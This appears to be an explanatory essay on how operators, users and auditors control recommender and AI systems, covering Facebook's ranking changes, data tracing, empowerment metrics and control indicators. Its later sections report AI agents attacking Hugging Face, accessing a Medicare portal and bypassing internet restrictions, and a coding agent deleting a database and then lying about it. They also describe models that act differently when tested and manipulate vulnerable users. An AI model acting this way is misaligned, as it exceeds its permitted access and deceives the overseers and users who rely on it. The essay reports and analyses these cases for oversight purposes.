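
Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" had much slower effects. A CNN report carried by KEYT describes internal documents showing that the company planned the change in December 2017, when it had a problem with engagement. It launched the new ranking early in 2018. The formula gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and considered the relationship between the people involved.

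According to an internal research note dated 6 November 2019, the change had quickly helped with the engagement problem. But the Wall Street Journal (2021), drawing on leaked documents, reported that company researchers found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew comments and reactions. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. According to Gizmodo, lawyers for the whistleblower Frances Haugen cited an internal document in a complaint to the SEC, which stated that the approach had made misinformation and hate speech worse.

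An ordinary test on a small group of users could easily have missed these side effects, because it measures how readers react to existing posts, not how the launch changes which posts people write. Suppose an angrier headline brings a publisher 20% more traffic from users who have the new ranking. If 1% of its readers are in the test, the headline brings only 0.2% more traffic overall, and the publisher has little reason to change how it writes. Once everyone has the new ranking, the gain is 20%.

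Facebook detected the problem, or at least received a clear warning of it, in less than a year. The Journal reported that Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018, and the data scientists took up his complaint. Correction took longer. In spring 2020, Facebook removed a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users, but only for civic and health topics. According to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other topics if it reduced engagement. Changing a weight in a formula is technically simple, so most of the delay came from the company's reluctance to make the change.

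Facebook disputes this account. It said that the change was meant to improve people's experience and that partisan divisions existed before the formula (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied that the company had put engagement before safety, and the company objected that a selection from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about it (Fortune, 2021).

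The objection about history is reasonable about the size of the effect, since nobody can tell from staff memos how angry content on Facebook would have become under the old formula. It matters less for judging the company's control. Staff identified a side effect and tested a remedy, and management decided how widely to apply it, so the company was able to act whether or not its decision was right.

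### A ranking fault that took months to fix

In another case, Facebook's engineers tried to fix a problem and for months could not, according to Alex Heath's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (The Verge, 2022). In October 2021, they noticed a surge of misinformation in the news feed. The ranking system was failing to demote posts that it should have, including some from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged, and views of such posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

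The underlying error dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Once it did, engineers detected the problem quickly, but they took between 131 and 161 days to stop it, depending on which day in October they recognised the surge. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. If so, the harm was limited, but the five recurrences also show how hard an intermittent fault is to trace, since engineers could have mistaken each lull for a successful repair.

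The company could have switched off the ranking system and shown posts in date order. That would have ended the fault on the first day, but it would also have removed the demotions that still worked. Its stopping time was long because it had no way to isolate the fault with less disruption.

### Can Facebook trace what its ad systems do with data?

An operator may be able to switch a system off but unable to keep a narrower promise about it, such as not using people's religion to choose their ads. In a leaked 2021 document published by the technology news site Motherboard, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote that they did "not have an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data. They compared user data to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can put back in the bottle. Without adequate control, they could not confidently commit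 to keeping a given kind of data out of a given use.

A spokesperson replied that the document did not show that the company was breaking the law and left out its extensive privacy controls. Company representatives mentioned one such control, a marker that follows data whose owner has opted out of its use for advertising. They also acknowledged that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

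Court records support the engineers' account of how little the company had written down. In January 2022, in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Meta (2022) told a court-appointed expert that it had not previously compiled descriptions of each data system's common functions or full lists of the teams that used it. At a hearing in March, reported by The Intercept (2022), the expert asked what personal data about 55 subsystems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he didn't believe any single person could answer and that doing so would take a significant team effort. He explained that engineers rarely drew diagrams of which data flowed through a system and that the code often served as its own documentation.

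Meta had no document or tool that could show where all user data was stored. This is more serious than one engineer not knowing, which Meta's spokesperson said was no surprise, a fair reply for any large company. Zarashaw said that finding what was missing from the file users can download about themselves would take even more work than building the file had.

The company has since built such a tool, which traces data from source to destination (Meta, 2025). Meta first spent several years cataloguing millions of tables, models and other assets. The tool analyses code for possible data flows. Because some of that code never runs, the tool also samples live requests and compares inputs with outputs. If someone enters "Buddhist" on a dating profile and the same word appears in a log, the tool records a flow with high confidence. If the input is a list of two religions and the log stores only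 the number 2, the values don't match, so the tool marks the flow as uncertain and sends it to human reviewers.

Any system that inspects only a sample of requests will take longer to find rare forbidden flows, some of which may involve very sensitive data. As an invented example, suppose this one inspects one request in 1,000. The chance of catching a flow at least once in *n* occurrences is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A flow that occurs 1,000 times a day has a 63% chance of being caught within a day, but one that occurs ten times a day has about a 50% chance of being caught within 69 days.

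In January 2025, Meta still listed wider coverage of its data-flow tracing among its goals. By October, *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) described the tracing as continuous across the company's entire infrastructure. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, by the engineers Jha and Aydin, describes a map of data flows with billions of links. Meta has probably gained a good deal of control since 2021, but these are the company's own accounts, and a tool that runs everywhere can still miss some flows.

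### Unable or unwilling?

A company that rejects a fix because of its drawbacks still controls its system, though the public may have no way to change that decision. According to the Journal, Facebook was unwilling to apply its 2020 remedy more widely. The ranking fault was a loss of control, because engineers could not repair it for months. Users saw unwanted posts in both cases and could not have told whether Facebook was unwilling or unable to fix the problem.

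We can distinguish a company that was unable to fix a fault from one that was unwilling by asking what it tried. If staff found a remedy that worked in a test and managers rejected it, the company was unwilling to use it. If staff had permission and resources but their repairs failed, the company was unable to fix the fault. Many cases are less clear because a company can end almost any fault if it accepts large enough losses, such as those from closing the service. Anyone who claims that a company was unable to fix a fault should therefore state the largest losses the company would have accepted.

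A company that is unwilling to document its systems can also become unable to explain them. For years, Facebook's engineers documented little of how data moved, which presumably saved time. When courts and regulators asked about this, the company could not answer quickly even if it wanted to. A former employee told Motherboard that the leaked admission was damning but also gave Facebook legal cover, since the company could plausibly claim not to know what data it had. If this inability excused a company, others would have a reason not to keep records.

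The distinction affects which remedy will work. Suppose a fix would cost a company $50 million, while leaving the fault in place costs it $10 million and costs the public much more. A fine could persuade the company to act if the expected fine exceeds $40 million, so with a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine itself would have to exceed $160 million. Knight already had enough reason to act, because its loss was 38 times the penalty it later paid. The threat of a fine can't help engineers who don't know which server is faulty, so for a company in Knight's position, a regulator has to require working controls before the system runs.

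### AI agents in 2026

The same measures apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was attacked on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's detection time was therefore about nine days from the start of the attack and a week from its end. In August, OpenAI learned that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier.

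OpenAI could still stop its systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI stopped another run after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents over the summer instead, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

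These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI could stop training and was willing to give something up to do so, but they don't make up for slow detection. The attack had ended before the company knew about it, so no off switch could have shortened it, and a pause in August could not undo access in June. An operator whose systems can do harm within two days needs to detect faults within hours, even if it can reliably shut the systems down afterwards.

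### What makes correction hard

Several models usually work together, so changing one may not change the result. If an operator halves the scores its ranking model gives misleading posts, but the step that gathers candidate posts learns to supply twice as many misleading ones, users may see about as many as before. A feed with 20 models has 190 pairs that could interact, and engineers can't test every combination. Knight's failure came from an interaction between only two versions of one program.

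A fault can keep affecting a system after engineers fix it, because behaviour recorded during the fault becomes training data. Suppose a model retrains every day on the last 30 days of behaviour, and a fault lasts ten days. When engineers fix it, a third of the training data comes from the faulty period. That share stays the same for 20 days, then falls to zero by day 30 after the fix. If the fault also led people to follow new accounts, its effects may last longer still. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, describe how apparently trivial failures in recommenders can build on one another in this way. The resulting poor recommendations may then speed up the process.

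People also have to act in sequence. Someone must notice an alert, pass it on, find the cause, approve a repair and install it. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of happening in time, all five happen in time only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Adding independent checks improves the odds, because only one has to catch the error. Three checks that each catch half of all errors would together catch 87.5% of them. The SEC found that Knight could have prevented its loss with a simple second check of the installation or by monitoring the warning emails, but Knight did neither.

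Checks are rarely fully independent, though. Kennedy and colleagues cite research on algorithmic decisions in which human overseers acted correctly only about half the time, mainly because they followed their organisation's goals instead of principles of responsible AI. The research did not concern emergency repairs, so the figure may not apply to them. But if three checkers work for a company that discourages delays, that pressure may cause all three to miss the same error.

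Stopping a system costs more when the company depends on it for revenue. Meta's forecast advertising revenue for 2026 averages about $28 million an hour. An hour's shutdown would cost somewhat less, because some advertisers would spend the money later. Even so, few managers would order one on a vague suspicion. An operator can lower this cost by dividing the system into parts that it can stop separately, for example by country or by feature.

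### What records would an auditor need?

Outsiders can observe a few of these quantities, such as the date of a public incident. For the rest, an auditor needs records that the operator made at the time.

| Measure | Records | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Dated log of changes to code and data, stored samples of outputs, all alerts, staff reports and outside complaints | Time of recognition minus time of first faulty output, with separate times for symptom and cause |
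| Stopping time | Timeline of each incident, every attempted repair, outputs after each repair, results of practice shutdowns | Time of last faulty output minus time of recognition |
| Predictability | Forecasts written before each change, test results, and effects after launch, including side effects | Share of effects within the predicted range, and average width of the ranges |
| Cost of stopping | Revenue and service lost in outages and practice shutdowns, contracts, restart costs | Loss for each hour and each part of the system |

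Paperwork alone isn't enough. The market access rule required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The description left out an important trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. In March the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He missed the drafting error and believed he was certifying that the controls themselves complied. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything in it.

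An auditor therefore has to test the controls directly. Protiviti, a consulting firm, assessed Facebook's privacy programme under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The order barred Protiviti from relying mainly on management's assertions. For automated systems, tests could include practice shutdowns and harmless planted faults, similar to the planted errors used to test people who review individual decisions.

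Planted faults also correct a bias in the incident log, which contains only faults that someone found. Suppose an operator has ten faults in a year, detects six within two days and never notices the other four. The average detection time in its log is under two days. If an auditor plants 20 faults and staff find 12 within a month, the estimated detection rate is 60%, which the operator could not have calculated from its log alone. The estimate is rough with so few faults, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

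To tell whether a company couldn't fix a system or chose not to, the auditor would also need a record of every fix that staff proposed and managers declined, with the test results, the expected cost and the reason. Companies have little incentive to keep such a record, since it could be used against them in court. The public learned about the fixes Facebook had declined only because an employee copied internal documents before she left.

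## Can a single measure capture control?

Reachability and barrier-to-exit describe how much control users have, performative power describes the control held by operators, and error-catching rates describe the control held by reviewers. A regulator comparing two video apps might prefer a single number in place of all these measures. The most general candidate is empowerment, which comes from information theory. Simpler approaches are to ask people how much control they feel they have, or to combine several warning signs into one score.

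### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its empowerment is the maximum mutual information between its actions and the states that follow:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all *p*(*a*)

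*A* is the action, *S* is the resulting state, and *p*(*a*) is how often the agent chooses each action. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the state:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*), where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

Suppose a video app has four buttons, each of which reliably brings up a different feed. If the user presses them equally often, an observer who can't see which one she pressed has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which feed will appear. Seeing the press removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

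Now suppose the system follows her choice only half the time and otherwise picks one of the four feeds at random. The feed she asked for appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the others with probability 0.125. For someone who knows which button she pressed, the remaining uncertainty about the feed is −0.625 log₂ 0.625 − 3 × 0.125 log₂ 0.125, or 1.55 bits. Her empowerment is therefore 2 − 1.55 = 0.45 bits. If all four buttons bring up the same feed, her empowerment is 0, because the feed doesn't depend on what she presses.

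| System | Chance of getting the chosen feed | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons that always work | 100% | 2 bits |
| Four buttons that work half the time, otherwise a random feed | 62.5% | 0.45 bits |
| Four buttons that work half the time, otherwise an error message | 50% | 1 bit |
| Two buttons that always work | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1,000 buttons that work a fifth of the time, otherwise a random feed | 20% | 1.28 bits |

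Replacing the random feed with an error message lowers the user's chance of getting what she chose, but it more than doubles her empowerment. The increase is partly reasonable, because she can tell that the button failed and press it again. The thousand unreliable buttons fail about four times in five, yet they score higher than two buttons that always work. That is harder to defend, because the two working buttons give her more control if control means reliably achieving a goal.

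The result also depends on how long a sequence of actions the researcher considers. In the original version, *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent observes immediately afterwards. A button that works only after three presses in a row therefore gives a user no empowerment over one press but some over three. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher counts as different. A feed may offer many bits of empowerment if every selection of videos counts as a separate state, but one or two if only the topic counts.

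### What the bits leave out

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that empowerment depends only on the probability of each state after each action, so nobody has to specify a reward. This is useful because operators and researchers rarely know what a user wants. But it also means that four buttons for four kinds of gambling video give a user 2 bits of empowerment, while a switch that turns gambling videos off gives only 1, even if the user is trying to stop gambling and would rather have the switch.

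She might even choose less empowerment. If she permanently removes the gambling feed from a set of four, her empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, even though she got what she wanted. In the 2020 phone experiment, some people made a similar choice when they kept daily limits they could not immediately override. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) cites extensions that combine empowerment with a reward. These could be set to count only the outcomes a user values, but someone would then have to find out what those are.

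Empowerment also leaves out how much energy or time it takes to act. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy. For a feed, the user's time is more relevant. If she can find and press any of the four working buttons in ten seconds, they give her 12 bits per minute. If each takes two minutes to find in a menu, they give her 1 bit per minute.

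The maximum covers every action open to the user, including those she doesn't know about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that an agent's estimate of its own empowerment depends on its model of the world. A user who has found only two of the four buttons would estimate 1 bit instead of 2. They also require that the agent can sense its influence, so a setting that stops an app from selling her data would add nothing to her empowerment if she could never observe the difference.

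### Measuring human empowerment around AI systems

Recent research has used empowerment to study how an AI assistant affects people other than its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few available meeting rooms. This helps the manager but makes it harder for other staff to organise their own work.

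Effective empowerment is calculated from how often a person actually takes each action, rather than from the frequencies that would give the maximum. If a user presses the first of four working buttons 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, her effective empowerment is 0.24 bits, although her maximum is still 2 bits. A user who could change her feed but never tries would have a high maximum but an effective empowerment of zero.

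Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each tried to reach a goal square, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant could move boxes, and the researchers trained it to increase the user's empowerment. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

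The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. On the same grids, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment often enough. For example, an assistant might make ten more such choices than the reference assistant, each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If its other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in total.

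This method can detect a loss that a list of accessible places would miss. If the assistant opened a door at random times, the bystander could still get through it but couldn't influence when it opened. However, any drop counts as disempowerment under the paper's definition, so the percentages don't show how large the losses were. The simulated people also followed fixed rules, whereas real colleagues would complain or start booking rooms earlier.

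An assistant could instead try to protect other people's options. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), simulated agents maximised either their own empowerment or another agent's. Neither study estimates how much empowerment real people have gained or lost through AI. To calculate empowerment exactly for a large feed, researchers would need the probability of every relevant outcome after every relevant sequence of actions, which quickly becomes impractical.

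### Settings that did nothing

Asking people whether they feel in control is much easier. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better with more of it. Felt control may therefore partly track actual control, but experiments on feed settings show that the two can differ.

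Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, interviewed people and ran an online study with an experimental feed. Users were more satisfied when the feed had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a slider for how popular the posts were, but in the non-working version it randomised the posts. When the results didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that existing settings on real platforms had little effect on satisfaction, and that people often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly.

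A larger follow-up found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, analysed data from 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, while others had a working popularity slider, a non-working slider, or a button that swapped the first two threads. In the 2018 study, the non-working slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

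Most people who had a slider ignored it, which helps explain the small average effect. Among those who used the dud slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between the studies. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them let people see more posts. Part of the apparent placebo effect may therefore have been a real benefit.

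Research on choice in general also suggests that such illusions are limited. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, in *Psychological Science*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

Offering people control can also have mixed effects. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from an invented platform but offered a filter to only half the participants. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. However, people who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had not received the offer, an effect that a satisfaction score alone would miss.

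### Why surveys and behaviour disagree

People can mean different things by feeling in control. In a follow-up experiment by Hsu and colleagues, people who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control, but they weren't more satisfied. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used the slider may have meant that they had. Maximum and effective empowerment differ in the same way. Answers to the survey's two questions about control were also only weakly correlated (0.36), compared with 0.66 for its two questions about satisfaction.

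Behaviour is ambiguous too, since a user may stop pressing "Not interested" because it worked or because it didn't. Design can also change how much control people feel without giving them more choice over what the system recommends. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that users of a TikTok feed felt more agency when they had to start each video themselves. The pause before each video may help someone decide whether to keep watching, but it doesn't let them choose what the system recommends next.

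Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose power over their lives while still feeling in charge. They warn that AI systems could increasingly cause people's actions while preserving that feeling. If so, we can't rely on users to report the most serious losses, but we still need their reports because only they can say which outcomes they wanted.

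In *A guideline for understanding and measuring algorithmic governance in everyday life*, Latzer and Festic propose combining interviews, an online survey and tracking of what users do. Their approach covers four areas of daily life: social and political orientation, recreation, commercial transactions and socialising. They point out that people fit algorithms into their routines and stop noticing them, so a survey alone could miss much of the algorithms' influence. Tracking can record that someone gets most of her news from a feed, and an interview can reveal whether she knows that an algorithm chose it.

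They also recommend comparing these services with online and offline alternatives, since tracking only what a user does in an app can make her seem more dependent on it than she is.

Researchers can compare felt with actual control directly by asking people what a button will do and then testing it. If users expect "Not interested" to remove 80% of similar videos and it removes 11%, they overestimate its effect by 69 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues caution that asking people about their expectations can strengthen them. They suggest asking instead how a feature works or why people use it, and checking the answers against what the feature does.

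### Adding indicators together

A composite indicator combines several measurements into one number or level. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine seven signs that AI models may be escaping control into a single level. At level 1, researchers see such behaviour only in tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, at least two signs appear together in the same system, and level 4 includes cases with three or more. They don't say which level applies today.

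The report's example of the coding agent that deleted a production database shows how hard the scale can be to apply. According to the report, the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. The report treats this behaviour as evidence of three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. It also calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. Level 4 lists further conditions, such as widespread incidents, but it is unclear whether one is enough or all must hold. The event could therefore belong at either level.

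Counting the seven indicators gives each one equal weight, even though they overlap. An agent that tells a small lie to hide a mistake could therefore score higher than one that steals a large sum of money, because the lie could count as deception, scheming and self-preservation, while the theft might count only as unauthorised acquisition of resources.

A composite score for user control would have similar problems. Suppose a regulator scores two feeds from 0 to 1 on how much users can change and how easily they can change it.

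| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| How much users can change | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| How easily they can change it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Simple average | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average with 60% of the weight on ease | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| The two scores multiplied | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Feed A scores higher than feed B on the simple average but lower under the other two methods. If the pass mark were 0.5, both feeds would pass on the simple average, only feed B would pass with extra weight on ease, and neither would pass if the regulator multiplied the scores. Multiplying makes sense if users need both qualities, because a powerful setting that nobody can find would score zero. But the right method depends on what the score is for, so the regulator can't determine it from the data.

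When a score has consequences, those being rated have a reason to improve the score itself, whether or not control improves. An operator could easily improve its rating by adding prominent buttons that have little effect. AI models can also distort scores. The institute cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. A low score in a test may therefore underestimate the problem in real use.

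Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research in which language models learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰).

Counting incidents avoids the need to choose weights, but the counts are hard to interpret. The UK government-backed Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. If people used AI agents twice as much in July, or reported problems twice as often, the risk of each use may not have changed. The observatory counts cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, so a feed that just didn't reflect its users' wishes would probably not appear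 in the total.

### A profile instead of a score

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control depends on who holds it and at what level. A profile therefore records whose control we mean, over which goal, how much they can change, how much effort the change takes, how fast it happens and whether it is reversible. The table gives a profile for an invented video feed whose users each watch about 700 videos a week.

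| | User avoiding gambling | User seeking local news | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | At most one gambling video a week | At least ten local news videos a day | Half as many gambling videos for all users |
| How much can change | From 35 a week to 7 | From one a day to 20 | By half or more |
| Effort | 40 button presses, plus a few each week | Follow three accounts | Change one weight and test it |
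| Speed | Two weeks | Same day | One hour after testing |
| Reversibility | One evening of gambling videos undoes it, and recovery takes ten days | Yes, by unfollowing the accounts | The weight can go back at once, but its effects stay in the training data for 30 days |

The first user has a large influence, since she can remove 80% of the gambling videos, but she still sees seven times as many as she wants, so she has no control over the goal she set. If she accepted ten a week, by the same figures she could achieve that, though with considerable effort. The user who wants local news gets it the same day. An average of the two users would describe neither, and including the operator would make the feed look controllable for someone who can't change the weight.

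Reviewers and advertisers would need separate columns. For a moderator who approves video removals, "how much can change" could be the share of wrong removals she catches. An advertiser trying to win new customers could record how many more it gains when it changes its instructions.

A profile should also show how much results vary between people. Most users might be able to cut gambling videos to seven a week, while those who have watched many of them can't get below 20. These heavier viewers may be the people who most need the button to work. Regulators could set a minimum standard for each entry in the profile and for the worst-served users, so that an operator couldn't make up for a slow, unreliable control by offering many options.

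A profile, like a composite score, still requires a regulator to choose goals and thresholds. An operator could also optimise for the test goals while neglecting others, though the regulator could make this harder by changing some of them each year. A profile is harder to turn into a ranking than a single score, but it lets people see which requirement a feed failed and dispute the threshold without having to break down an average.

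### Who holds the data?

Outsiders can fill in much of the two user columns. They can ask users about their goals, count the steps to find a button, and use volunteers or test accounts to measure how quickly the feed responds. They can check reversibility with copied accounts, as in the TikTok experiment. But these tests show only what particular strategies achieve. Calculating the most a user could change generally requires data from the operator.

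Only the operator has complete records of how results vary across users, how many people tried a setting and gave up, and how its changes affected users. Only the operator knows whether its system treated test accounts as fake and how much time and revenue it would lose by changing a weight.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get some of this data. Like Article 38, it applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't cover the invented feed if only 5 million Europeans used it. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the platform to provide data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and keep the data secure. Their work must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. A study of whether young users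 can avoid gambling videos would probably qualify, because systemic risks include harm to minors and to mental health.

Researchers have been able to apply for data under detailed rules since 29 October 2025. Examples in the rules include what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of tests of new features. Researchers could use this data to estimate how results vary between users and how quickly recommendations changed after people used a button. The operator's own tests could show how a new weight affected gambling videos.

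Article 40 also lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use a platform's public data, such as view counts, without full vetting. This data can show which videos are popular but not what a particular user could have changed.

Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a data request if they don't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. They might use these grounds to resist handing over a working copy of the ranking model, which an exact reachability calculation could require. Regulators can separately order a platform to explain how its recommender works and was tested, but that explanation goes to the regulator, not to researchers.

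Article 40 gives access to existing data but doesn't oblige an operator to run new experiments. If the operator never tested whether its "Not interested" button reduces gambling videos, its records will show what happened to people who pressed it, but those people may differ from those who didn't. Researchers would need their own randomised test to find out what the button did.
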